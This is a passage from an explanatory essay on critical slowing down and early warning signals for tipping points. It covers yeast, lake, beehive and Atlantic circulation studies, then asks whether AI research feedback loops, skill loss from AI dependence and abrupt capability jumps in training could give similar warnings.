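The derivation assumes that the system is near its resting state, because g² can be safely ignored only when the gap is small. Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024) note in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* that strong random disturbance breaks this assumption. A system may also look settled while it is still moving towards a different state. Van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer (2021) report in *No warning for slow transitions* that fragmented forests in England had not reached their new balance after a thousand years.

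The driver also has to change slowly compared with how fast the system recovers. Van der Bolt and colleagues tested this with simulations, mainly of an overharvested population. They ran the system at ten response speeds, 100 times each, and analysed the 2,500 data points before each collapse. The more slowly the system responded, the fewer runs showed a significant rise in the signals. Speeding up the driver had much the same effect. In some systems, a fast enough driver can cause a collapse at a level that would have been harmless if reached gradually. The valley never flattens before such a collapse, so there is no slowing to detect.

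The warning works only if the shocks are small and their strength stays roughly constant. A big enough shock can throw the ball over a hill of any height, as when a single hot spell kills a coral reef, and the earlier data will contain no sign of it. Shocks that gradually get stronger cause a false alarm, because doubling s quadruples the variance even if the system is no closer to tipping. The correlation does not depend on s, so most researchers want to see both signals rise before they believe either.

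Someone also has to measure the right thing often enough. A standing person corrects their balance about three times a second, so half a minute of data covers many recoveries. For the deep ocean, several decades of data may be too little. Measuring more often helps only up to a point. If k falls from 1 per year to 0.1, the correlation between monthly measurements rises only from 0.92 to 0.99, which is easy to miss. With measurements five years apart, it rises from 0.01 to 0.61, but a record contains very few of them. Existing records may also be unsuitable because many monitoring programmes deliberately space their samples to avoid correlation between them, as Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012) note in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*.

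Even if all this holds, the valley also has to become shallower as the tipping point approaches. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe work by Titus and Watson on populations whose valley gets narrower and steeper instead. Recovery then speeds up, and both signals fall before the collapse. Slowing can also come before a smooth, reversible change. A rising signal therefore suggests that some kind of threshold may be near, but it does not show whether crossing it would be a disaster.

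### Bacteria, yeast and a lake

By 2009 physicists and physiologists had seen critical slowing down in lasers and nerve cells. In 2012 two teams reported it in laboratory populations that could collapse.

Annelies Veraart and colleagues studied cyanobacteria, microbes that need light but are harmed by too much of it. In a dense population, the cells shade one another. If the light becomes too strong, some die, the survivors get less shade, and the whole population collapses. The team disturbed the population slightly as they raised the light level. The population recovered more slowly as the light approached the critical level, and the correlation between successive measurements rose too.

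Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012) objected in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* that earlier experiments, including this one, had not located the tipping point directly. They located one in baker's yeast. Yeast cells break sucrose down outside their walls and share the resulting sugar, so they grow about 40% faster at medium densities than at low ones, where each cell has few neighbours to share with. Every day the team moved a small fraction of each population into fresh sucrose solution and discarded the rest, which worked like a death rate. When they kept 1 cell in 250, the populations always survived. When they kept between 1 in 500 and 1 in 1,600, a population survived only if it started out dense enough. When they kept fewer than that, every population died out.

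The team then held populations at fixed dilutions and watched them for five days. Fluctuations began to grow at a dilution of about 1 in 1,000, well before the tipping point, and more than quadrupled relative to population size. Beyond 1 in 1,200, the time fluctuations stayed correlated rose from less than two days to more than a week. A separate test showed the shrinking safety margin directly. After a day in salty water, populations at mild dilutions recovered, while those at harsher dilutions died out.

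This is a very clean confirmation, partly because the team had at least 46 copies of the population at each dilution. Five days of data from a single population would hardly be enough to measure a week-long correlation. The experiment also shows how far from the tipping point the signals appear, but not how much warning time they would give. That depends on how fast conditions are getting worse, and the researchers held conditions constant.

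Carpenter, Cole and colleagues did measure time in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), using a whole lake. Small fish dominated the lake, which had only 39 adult largemouth bass to eat them. The team added 12 bass in July 2008 and another 30 in June and July 2009. They expected the bass to thin out the small fish, letting larger zooplankton (tiny drifting animals) take over and change the growth of algae. They compared the lake with a nearby one where bass already dominated.

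The bass bred, and by late August 2009 there were about 1,300 young. The small fish began to gather in shoals, probably for safety, and their numbers fell. By about 18 August 2010 the two lakes had similar numbers of small fish and similar amounts of zooplankton and algae, and the team treated the change as complete.

The main signals came from chlorophyll, the green pigment in algae, which floating sensors measured every five minutes. Its estimated recovery rate was close to zero for most of July 2009. Its variance was high for most of that year and into early 2010, and at times far higher than in the comparison lake. So the warning came about thirteen months before the shift was complete.

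Carpenter and colleagues say they designed the experiment to give themselves the best possible chance of detecting the signals. They changed the lake slowly relative to the lifespan of its plankton, they knew which change to expect, and they could use the second lake to rule out the weather as a cause. The thirteen months are also counted to the end of the shift, not to the point of no return, which nobody located. That point may have come as early as the summer of 2009, when the young bass hatched and the signals were just appearing. The team did not test whether removing the bass at that stage would have saved the old food web.

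## How often do early warning signals work outside the model?

Early warning signals may work less often than published studies suggest. In a 2024 review, Dakos and colleagues found 229 papers that had looked for the signals in real data. About 68% reported success, 3.4% reported failure, and the rest had mixed or unclear results. The reviewers advise caution about these figures, partly because journals prefer positive results. Many of the successes also came from simple laboratory systems, and most researchers chose a system they already knew had tipped, then searched the earlier data for a warning.

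People deciding whether to act need to know how often the signals appear before a collapse and how often they appear when no collapse follows.

### The trouble with studying only collapses

*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) compares the hindsight problem to a mistake in a criminal trial. A mathematics instructor told a California court that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description. The court convicted a man who matched, but the state's Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 1968. Any one innocent person is very unlikely to match, but a few innocent people among millions may, and the prosecutors had picked out someone who did.

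Researchers who search history for collapses select rare events, some of which may have happened by chance. Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a certain size. They kept conditions constant, so no tipping point was approaching, but the population still died out in 266 runs. Before many of these collapses, the variance and the correlation between successive observations rose more strongly than in otherwise identical runs.

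This happens because a healthy population tends to return to its normal size, so only a quick run of bad luck can drive it extinct. During that run, each observation is close to the last one and far from the average, which raises both signals.

These populations all collapsed, but when the signal appeared, each was still more likely to recover than to die out. A forecaster who raised the alarm at every such run of bad luck would usually have been wrong, so these cases shouldn't count as successes. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), by the same two researchers, adds that any unusually large swing can raise variance, whether or not a collapse follows.

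Experiments like the one with yeast avoid this problem because researchers can watch every copy of the population, not only the ones that collapsed.

### How many collapses does a signal catch?

In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) also measured how well the signals could work if the theory were exactly right. They started with three records: a simulated population, a laboratory population of water fleas, and an Antarctic ice core covering the run-up to a glaciation. They fitted two models to each record, one of a stable system and one of a system heading for a tipping point. They then generated 500 artificial records from each model and checked whether a test could tell the two groups apart.

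One test looked for rising variance, and the other compared how well the two models fitted each record. The table shows how many of the approaching collapses each test detected when the researchers allowed false alarms in 5% of the stable systems.

| Record | Observations | Caught by rising variance | Caught by comparing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5% | 34% |
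| Antarctic ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% |

Someone who raised the alarm at random 5% of the time would also catch 5% of collapses, so rising variance was practically useless for the two real records. Catching 90% of collapses with it would mean accepting false alarms in 81% of stable water-flea populations and 93% of stable climates.

Comparing models worked much better, and its perfect score on the ice core suggests that a long record can help a lot. But the artificial records came from the same two models that the test compared, an advantage nobody has with a real lake or ocean. Boettiger and Hastings describe their results as a best case.

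They also object to the habit of setting the false alarm rate at 5% and accepting however many misses result, because this treats a false alarm as worse than a miss.

### Lakes, seas and beehives

Early warning signals have mostly performed poorly in field tests. *Do early warning indicators consistently predict nonlinear change in long-term ecological data?* (Burthe, Henrys and colleagues, 2016) examined 126 records of plankton, fish and birds from British lakes and the North Sea. The records covered 39 years on average. The team looked for turning points, where the long-term trend in a species' numbers changed, and checked whether the signals had risen significantly beforehand.

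Each result was a correct warning, a missed turning point or a false alarm. For variance, 9% were correct warnings, 38% were misses and 53% were false alarms. Rising variance therefore preceded only about one turning point in five, and about 85% of its warnings were false. Autocorrelation (the correlation between successive observations) did slightly better. It preceded about one turning point in four, and 79% of its warnings were false.

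This may be a harsh test, because a fish population can start to decline for many reasons, most of which have nothing to do with a tipping point. *Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems* (Gsell, Scharfenberger and colleagues, 2016) tested four indicators under more favourable conditions. The researchers chose five lakes with well-documented sudden shifts that ecologists thought they could explain, and used that knowledge to decide what to measure. This gave them 16 records.

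In 14 of the 16 records, at least one indicator rose or fell as the theory predicts, sometimes more than ten years before the shift. Chance could produce a similar result, since four coins tossed together show at least one head 94% of the time, or 15 times in 16. Individually, the indicators moved in the expected direction in 56% of cases. Variance and autocorrelation rose together in only five records. Gsell and colleagues had no data from similar lakes that stayed stable, so they could not measure how often the indicators would give false alarms there.

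Marten Scheffer, whose 2009 review made the signals famous, later described them more modestly. He told Resource (2017), the magazine of Wageningen University, that a shift "can never be predicted because it also involves a coincidental effect". He said researchers could still measure whether a system was losing vitality, and that his group now called the signals "indicators of resilience" to avoid misunderstandings.

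O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, suggest that the results are poor partly because real tipping points are uncommon. They studied 18 cases of plant and animal plankton in nine lakes. To count as a tipping point, a shift had to be abrupt, both over time and in response to a small change in conditions. The plankton also had to show two distinct states, with signs that reversing the conditions would not immediately reverse the shift. Only four of the 18 cases met these requirements. Several others changed abruptly, but apparently not through a tipping point.

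That partly defends the theory, which never predicted a warning before every kind of change. It is less helpful to a lake manager, who wants to know about any collapse and usually can't tell in advance what kind it will be.

A test on honey bees included the healthy comparison group that Gsell's team lacked. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) used temperatures recorded every 20 minutes in ten Italian hives. Five hives were heavily infested with parasitic mites and eventually collapsed. Beekeepers treated the other five, which survived.

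Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the hives that later collapsed, as the theory predicts, but they often rose in the healthy hives too. The team scored each indicator by how often it ranked a collapsing hive as in more danger than a surviving one, so guessing would score 50%. With daily temperatures, variance scored 32% and autocorrelation 48%. With the full 20-minute data, they scored 53% and 38%. The best indicator was a falling average temperature, which scored 57% with the daily data and 66% with the full data. Ten hives are too few to settle the matter, but the indicators also did poorly in the team's simulations. A year of simulated measurements never gave a lasting, statistically significant signal, however often the team sampled. With a much longer record, the signals emerged after about 1,600 days, but mites can destroy a colony within one or two years.

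Proverbio and colleagues conclude that a system can have a tipping point, and even slow down before it, and still not be usefully predictable. They still see some value in a poor warning. If a beekeeper can treat a hive cheaply, an unreliable alert a month early may be worth having.

### Collapses that give no warning

A single large shock, such as the hot spell that kills a coral reef, can tip a system that shows no slowing. Boettiger and Hastings give the example of a fishing fleet that suddenly increases its catch and drives a fish population below the size at which it can recover. No one could have predicted this from the fish alone, but someone watching the fleet might have.

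Change can also be too fast for a system to follow. In the earlier picture of a ball in a valley, this is like sliding the whole valley sideways. The ball rolls along if the valley moves slowly, but if the valley moves fast enough, the ball falls behind and the hill passes underneath it, leaving the ball on the other side of the hill.

A small change to the equation from the previous section shows this. There the system followed dx/dt = m − x². Now suppose the valley moves at a steady speed v, so that

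dx/dt = m − (x − vt)²

Let y be the ball's position relative to the moving valley, so y = x − vt. Then

dy/dt = m − v − y²

This is the original equation with m − v in place of m. Moving the valley at speed v therefore brings the system as close to tipping as lowering m by v would. If m is 0.25, the ball keeps up at any speed below 0.25 and falls behind at any speed above it, even though m never changes.

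Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025) say in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points* that the signals cannot anticipate this kind of collapse, while Dakos and colleagues say that they sometimes could. Either can be right in the equation above, where the recovery rate is 2√(m − v). If the valley speeds up gradually, recovery slows and a patient observer might notice. But if the speed jumps from 0.1 to 0.3, the system goes from safe to doomed with no period of slow recovery in between.

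Gradual change probably weakens many ecosystems until an ordinary shock can make them collapse. Early warning signals can then show that the risk is growing, even though nobody can predict the shock. Detecting this growing risk is close to what Scheffer meant by measuring resilience.

### Do newer methods help?

Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe a second generation of methods in their 2026 review. Some combine measurements of many species. Others train neural networks on simulated collapses to learn patterns that variance and autocorrelation miss. Others use indicators from thermodynamics, which may give earlier warnings, or look for changes in spatial patterns, such as the patches of plants in dry grassland.

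O'Brien and colleagues tested two of these approaches on their lakes. Combining many species worked best. With yearly data, this approach correctly judged whether a lake was heading for a tipping point 71% of the time, but the plausible range was 47% to 87%, so it may have been no better than guessing. The researchers had also chosen the data-cleaning method that gave the most correct predictions in the lakes that did tip.

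The neural network, EWSNet, gave very different results depending on how its makers had scaled its training data. With monthly measurements, one version detected 92% of the tipping points but also raised a false alarm in 80% of the cases without one. The other version detected only 12% and raised a false alarm in 23%.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the first version may still be useful if missing a collapse is worse than intervening needlessly. This seems too generous, because an alarm would raise a 5% chance of a tipping point to only about 5.7%, and anyone who would act at 5.7% would almost certainly have acted at 5%. The second version's alarms were more common when no tipping point was coming, so an alarm should have been slightly reassuring. EWSNet's makers recommend adjusting it to each lake, which the researchers had not done, but this requires realistic simulations of the lake.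 The researchers ask whether someone with those simulations would learn more from them directly.

Indicators designed for a particular system have a better published record. Dakos and colleagues found that a method for detecting the onset of disease from networks of interacting molecules always had positive results. But researchers had used 44 of the 65 kinds of indicator in the review only once, so most have had little chance to fail.

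### When will the Atlantic circulation collapse?

The most prominent attempt to predict a date from these signals concerns the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC), a system of currents that carries warm, salty water north near the surface. The water cools, becomes denser and sinks, then flows back south at depth. Salt helps it sink, so if meltwater and rain dilute the northern Atlantic, the current weakens and brings less salt, which weakens it further. If that feedback is strong enough, the circulation has a tipping point. A collapse would make northern Europe much colder and shift rainfall in the tropics.

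In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen estimated in *Nature Communications* that the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) would collapse around the middle of this century if emissions continued as they were. Their 95% confidence interval ran from 2025 to 2095. Scientists have measured the full circulation continuously only since 2004, so the Ditlevsens used sea surface temperatures south of Greenland since 1870 as a stand-in.

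Their method relies on the same simple model of a tipping point, in which the recovery rate k is 2√m, so k² equals 4m. If the driver m falls at a steady pace, so does k². Anyone who can measure k at different times can then plot k² against time and extend the line to zero to find the date of the tipping point.

The estimated date of the tipping point is sensitive to small errors in the recovery rate, k. Suppose k was 1 at the start of a record and 0.71 fifty years later. Then k² has halved, and the tipping point is another 50 years away. If k is really 0.8, the tipping point is 89 years away, and if k is 0.6, it is only 28 years away. In yearly data, recovery rates of 0.71, 0.8 and 0.6 give correlations of 0.49, 0.45 and 0.55. Those differences are far smaller than the typical error of 0.16 for 30 yearly observations.

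The Ditlevsens had 150 years of monthly data, which reduces this kind of error. But their interval also depends on three assumptions that they cannot check with more data: that the AMOC follows the simple model, that its driver has worsened steadily, and that the temperature of one patch of sea represents the whole circulation.

Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues replied in *Science Advances* in 2024 that the uncertainties were too large to predict a collapse date from historical data. When they varied the temperature records and the ocean regions used to represent the circulation, the estimates ranged from 2050 to 8065.

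Old ocean records can also create a false signal. Rietkerk and colleagues describe a widely used dataset that fills gaps with the average for 1971–2000. Earlier decades have more gaps, so the ocean looks steadier than it was. As real measurements replace the averages, variance and autocorrelation can rise even if the ocean has not changed.

They also ran a simple model of the AMOC with a growing flow of fresh water. The AMOC reached a tipping point when the salt feedback was strong, but declined smoothly and reversibly when it was weak. Variance, autocorrelation and a more refined measure of recovery rose significantly in both cases. So even with a perfectly measured signal, we couldn't tell whether the AMOC was about to collapse or would just keep weakening.

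Climate models have not settled this. Tipping is common in simple models of the AMOC but rare in the most detailed ones, though Rietkerk and colleagues point out that the detailed models may be too stable. In 2025 Jonathan Baker and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the circulation weakened but survived in 34 climate models, even under extreme warming or extreme inputs of fresh water. Winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface, which sustained some of the flow. Later that year Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues examined simulations that continued past 2100. Under high emissions, dense water in the north eventually stopped sinking in every model. These results may be compatible, since a weak circulation can survive after its northern part has shut down, but they give very different impressions of how worried Europeans should be.

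Neither result supports the 2023 date. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, writing in June 2026, say that even a detectable signal cannot show exactly when a change will come, how large it will be or what form it will take. Rietkerk and colleagues doubt the signals, but they say the possible harm is bad enough to justify cutting emissions despite the uncertainty.

Another problem with waiting for proof is that people might find it hard to tell whether the AMOC had already passed its tipping point. Dakos and colleagues warn of this because the collapse would take decades.

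### Can people act in time?

Even a correct warning may arrive too late. *Turning back from the brink* (Biggs, Carpenter and Brock, 2009) tested this with a model of a fishery that could collapse from overfishing or from building along the shore. Managers can cut fishing quickly, but shoreline building, which damages fish habitat, can be reversed only gradually.

Managers could stop a shift caused by fishing even after it had begun, but to stop one caused by shoreline building, they had to act well before it started. The signals rose strongly only once the shift was under way, so managers who waited for a clear signal could still act in time if fishing was the cause, but were often too late if it was shoreline building.

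The two cases had the same model and the same signals, but differed in how quickly people could undo the damage. Biggs and colleagues conclude from this that researchers should work out what level of an indicator means danger, instead of only looking for a rise, and that governments should find ways to respond faster.

In 2017 Michael Pace and colleagues, including Carpenter, showed in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that a fast response could work in a real lake. They gradually added nutrients to an experimental lake to cause a bloom of cyanobacteria, and stopped when the warning signals passed levels they had set in advance. The algae soon declined to about the level in a nearby lake that had received no added nutrients. A third lake, where they kept adding nutrients, had a large bloom.

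This is the best evidence that people can use the signals to prevent a collapse, but the conditions made prevention about as easy as it gets. The people reading the instruments also controlled the nutrients, so they did not have to persuade anyone else to act, and the algae responded quickly once the supply stopped. They had also committed in advance to acting at a set threshold, so they had no reason to argue about it. A farming region whose fertiliser has been building up in lake mud for decades could not stop the supply that quickly. Pace and colleagues recommend keeping nutrients low in the first place as the safer policy.

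The point of no return may sometimes come after the tipping point, which gives people longer to act. Paul Ritchie and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2021 that a system can briefly pass its tipping point and still recover if conditions improve before it has moved too far. Similarly, a ball resting in a valley starts to roll slowly if the valley vanishes, and it can settle back in if the valley returns soon enough.

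The simple equation shows how long this grace period lasts. Suppose the driver m falls below zero, reaches a lowest value of −D, and comes back up along a parabola. The system just fails to escape when

m = −D + D²t²

because then the exact solution is x = −Dt, which starts in the valley and ends balanced on the hilltop. In this case m stays below zero for a time of 2/√D. The system recovers from any overshoot of the same depth that is shorter than this, and tips if the overshoot is longer.

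If m drops to −0.01, the overshoot can last almost 20 years. If it drops four times as far, to −0.04, the limit is 10 years. A system that responds ten times as slowly can survive an overshoot ten times as long. This is why Ritchie and colleagues think that slow parts of the climate, such as the AMOC, might survive temporary excessive warming. These limits don't account for random shocks, which could tip the system sooner.

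In the previous section's example, m fell by 0.0025 a year. If people began to slow that decline on the day m reached zero, and m then followed a parabola back up, they would have about 18 years to bring it back above zero. They would have to reverse the decline rather than just stop it, because if m stayed at −0.01, the system would have no resting place and would tip within a few decades.

A slow system gives people more time to correct an overshoot, but van der Bolt and colleagues found weaker signals in slower systems, so the overshoot is harder to notice. To correct it, people also have to be able to reverse the driver. The managers in Biggs's model could do this with fishing but not with the shoreline. For the AMOC, it would mean lowering global temperatures, which is much harder than stopping their rise.

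## Is AI development the kind of system that gives such signals?

Critical slowing down means slower recovery from disturbances, so researchers can look for it only in something that recovers. A clear lake becomes clear again after a storm, but AI development has no normal condition to return to, because companies spend more each year and their models keep improving. That makes AI development a poor candidate for this signal. But the thresholds people worry about work in different ways, and some involve something that can recover.

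### The research feedback loop

An intelligence explosion would probably begin with software, because a lab can put a better AI system to work on its own research almost at once, while better chips take years to design and manufacture. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how large this AI workforce could be. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and an AI system uses roughly 500,000 to do a researcher's day of work. If AI systems matched expert researchers and needed no more computing power to run than today's, OpenAI would have the equivalent of 20 million expert researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the few thousand that the leading companies now employ.

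Adding researchers may not speed up progress, because the easy discoveries run out. Chan and colleagues capture both effects in a number called the returns to research effort, or r. If a field's research workforce keeps doubling, its software quality doubles r times for each doubling of the workforce. Once AI does all the research, better software also enlarges the workforce. If r is below 1, doubling the workforce less than doubles software quality, so the workforce grows by less the next time and progress slows. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate. If r is above 1, each round adds more than the last and progress speeds up, until r falls or something else limits it.

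In symbols, let A be the quality of the software, λ (lambda) how much extra researchers help, and β (beta) how quickly new ideas get harder to find. After full automation,

dA/dt = c × A^(1 + λ − β)

where c is a constant, and r is λ/β. Ho and Whitfill estimated these numbers in 2025 from the history of three areas of AI research, and got central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues use the averages, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of quality then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress is then ten times as fast as at the start. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

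The equation also gives the pace along the way. After t months it is

starting pace / (1 − t/19)

so it doubles after nine or ten months, reaches about five times the starting pace after 15, and ten times after 17. As in the simple tipping-point model, most of the signal comes late. Suppose the tenfold pace were the point of no return and a halt took a year to arrange. Someone would have to start the halt in the fifth month, when progress was about 37% faster than at the start.

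(After 19 months the formula gives infinite progress, which is impossible. Chan and colleagues point out that the equation breaks down well before then, and that economists have tested it only on growth of a few percent a year.)

### Would recovery slow down before an explosion?

Before full automation, research also depends on people and chips, and their supply grows for reasons outside the loop. This gives AI progress a kind of resting state, a steady pace that it returns to after a setback. Let g be the growth rate of software quality, n the growth rate of the outside supply, and f the strength of the loop, measured so that the loop sustains itself at f = 1. The same model then gives

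dg/dt = g × [λn − β(1 − f)g]

The steady pace is λn / [β(1 − f)]. It is twice what it would be without AI's help when f is 0.5, and ten times when f is 0.9. If a chip shortage pushes progress off this pace, the gap closes at a rate of λn, which does not depend on f. So in this model, recovery takes just as long when the loop is about to run away as when AI does no research at all. Someone watching for slower recovery would see nothing unusual, even as the steady pace rose sharply.

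The sign to look for is therefore acceleration. Lake managers can measure recovery but usually don't know where the tipping point is. AI researchers know in theory that the loop runs away when f passes 1, or when r is above 1 after full automation, but they cannot yet measure either number well.

The estimates of r are very uncertain. Two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, so progress might fade even after full automation. Ho and Whitfill estimated the size of the workforce by counting published authors, which is a crude measure. Their data also come from years when computing power was growing fast, so they may have credited software with gains that came from hardware. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would raise r.

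### Is the loop strong enough?

Several things could slow the loop. Researchers need computing power for experiments. Nobody has shown whether those experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but if they do, the limited evidence suggests that software alone cannot produce an explosion. Data may also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress. In maths and coding, models can practise on problems that a computer checks, but in biology they may have to wait for real experiments. Some research tasks may be very hard to automate, and there are no good data on which ones. The biggest training runs can take three months or more, although labs can improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch.

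These frictions would give people more time, but they could also hide how strong the loop is. If a lab has automated everything except one stubborn task, its progress may look ordinary until someone automates that task too.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) estimates from current data that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that labs may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. Writing in September, he saw no sign of runaway acceleration. He still expects extremely fast progress by the standards of other technologies, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

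If Naam's measure of strength matches f, a loop at a tenth to a fifth of critical strength would raise the steady pace by only 11–25%. Less than six weeks after his essay, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's progress had recently roughly doubled in pace and that AI's help explained most of the increase. That would put f at nearly a half, well above Naam's range, though the comparison is rough because METR looked at benchmark scores and the formula assumes the pace has had time to settle.

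Naam's own figure also leaves less margin than it seems to, because a loop at 10–20% of critical strength needs only about two to three doublings to become critical. If its strength doubled every four months, a government that needed a year to respond would have to act when the loop was at 12.5%, which is within his range. The real doubling time may be much longer than four months, but nobody has measured how quickly the loop is getting stronger.

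Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, is agnostic about the explosion and doubts that the debate matters much in practice, because he expects AI to become strongly superhuman in most respects soon anyway. But the debate matters a lot for someone trying to time a halt, because steady progress would leave far more time to notice a problem than an explosion would.

Salvaggio (2026) gives a different reason for doubt in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Labs train models on tasks whose answers a computer can check, so getting better at them may not carry over to open-ended research. In one study, AI agents received research questions from unpublished papers, and the human researchers graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but did badly at the rest, and kept following approaches that had plainly failed. Chan and colleagues cite other tests in which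 AI systems were sometimes better than human experts at predicting which ideas would work. Both findings could be right, since picking the best idea from a list is easier than realising that your own has failed.

### Losing the ability to do without AI

Dependence on AI fits the theory better, because human skills can recover. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model a population that can do tasks itself or hand them to AI. In the model, people keep a skill by practising it, lose it by delegating, and learn slowly once they have almost none left. They delegate more when AI is better than they are and when others around them delegate. So a population that begins to lose its skills has more and more reason to rely on AI.

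In this model, K is the ability of AI relative to human experts. As long as K is below 1, there is a stable state in which people keep their full skills and delegate nothing. If a small disturbance, such as a free trial, gets people to delegate for a while, the extra delegation dies away at a rate proportional to 1 − K. Recovery therefore slows as K approaches 1, which is critical slowing down, and this follows directly from the equations. The rate is half its maximum at K = 0.5 and a tenth of it at K = 0.9, and at K = 1 there is no recovery.

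Park and colleagues also simulated 100 individuals with some randomness in their behaviour. Average skill stayed above 80% of its maximum while K was below 0.80, but fell to 59% at 0.85 and 16% at 0.90. Skill collapsed before K reached 1 because chance events pushed individuals into dependence while recovery was slow but still possible.

They suggest that researchers could watch data on human skills for slower recovery and rising variance. Ordinary skill data would rarely be good enough. The PISA school tests, which they use to fit the model, produced seven results between 2003 and 2022. At that rate, collecting the 30 observations needed for a basic estimate would take about 90 years. Hospitals could collect data more often, because doctors perform some procedures every day. But if skills were falling, the average would probably show it sooner than the variance, as the falling temperature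 did in the beehives.

An AI outage would be a more direct test. Researchers could measure how well people cope without the system and how long they take to regain their old standard, much as the yeast researchers did with salty water. In the model, outages also preserve skill by forcing people to practise. With K at 0.9, average skill settles at 13% if the AI never fails and at 35% if it is unavailable a quarter of the time.

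The loss of skill is the part of this work that has been measured. Students who practised with GPT-4 for four sessions scored 17% lower than others on an exam taken without it. After 12 weeks of using AI, endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, found 21% fewer growths when working without it. Park and colleagues fitted a rate of forgetting to each result, but a curve with one adjustable number can always pass through one data point, so these fits do not test the model. The model's fit to PISA scores from 15 countries is more impressive because it uses only three adjustable numbers for 102 results. However, those results track internet use, and many other things affect school maths.

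The threshold comes only from the equations. Park and colleagues say so, and call it a hypothesis until long-term studies have tested it. Nobody has seen a population keep its skills at one level of AI and suddenly lose them at a slightly higher one.

If the threshold is real, the warning period may already be over. Park and colleagues estimate K from four benchmarks, including medical and law exams. They put GPT-3.5 at 0.57, its successor GPT-4 at 0.86 in March 2023, and later models at 0.94 and above. They treat these figures as upper limits, since passing an exam is easier than doing the job. Still, K jumped across most of the dangerous range in one model generation, while some skills fade over decades. At the forgetting rate they estimate for airline pilots, people who delegated everything would take about 29 years to lose half their skill. Early-warning theory requires the driver to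 change slowly compared with the system, but here the driver, K, changes faster than people lose these skills.

### Sudden changes during training

A lab trains a language model largely by having it predict the next word in huge amounts of text. The average error, called the loss, usually falls smoothly, but particular abilities can appear abruptly. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study by Olsson and colleagues of 34 models, in which every model with more than one layer suddenly got better at using earlier parts of a text to predict later ones after training on about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. If a dangerous ability could appear that suddenly, the lab would want to detect it during training.

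Some of these jumps come from how researchers score models, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023. Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts only if all ten are right. If a model's accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, its score on whole answers goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. The model improves steadily, but the scoring makes the improvement look sudden.

Other jumps still appear under smoother scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), the probability that models assigned to correct exam answers rose once the loss fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models trained to add that differed only in their random starting points split into distinct groups, even on a continuous measure of error.

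*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied ten training runs for each of five sizes of small language model. On a simple repetition task, the probability a model gave to the right next word stayed tiny, then jumped between one saved version and the next. The jump came at different times in different runs, and did not happen at all in some of the smaller models. It coincided with changes in the models' attention patterns, which determine which earlier words they draw on. When the researchers copied the new patterns into the version saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability.

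Yet *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a re-analysis of thousands of models on twelve benchmarks that found no classic sharp jump in any of them. This does not rule out sudden jumps in particular abilities, because a benchmark tests many small abilities at once, and the total can rise smoothly if each one jumps at a different time.

Physicists have found critical slowing down in language models, but not of a kind that would help anyone judge when to halt AI development. In *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2026) varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. A small model repeated itself at low temperatures and wrote gibberish at high ones. Near the boundary between the two, the mix of nouns, verbs and other parts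 of speech took much longer to settle as the text went on.

That slowing happens along the generated text, and it does not measure how the model recovers from disturbances during training. Nakaishi and colleagues also examined versions of the model saved at different points in training. The slowing first appeared around step 100 of 143,000, at the same time as the boundary, so someone watching for it would have learned about the change only when it happened.

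Some jumps may have no general warning. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly learns the underlying rule. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses a simplified model in which the randomness of training eventually pushes the network out of one valley and into a better one, which can happen without the first valley getting shallower.

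Signals designed for one specific change have done better. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) measured how much swapping the order of two batches of training examples affects a network. This measure rose before grokking in 26 of the 27 runs that grokked. With slow training, it rose when only 3–10% of the time to grokking had passed. That leaves plenty of time to respond, but it gives only a very rough date, since grokking could come anywhere from 10 to 33 times as far into the run as the signal.

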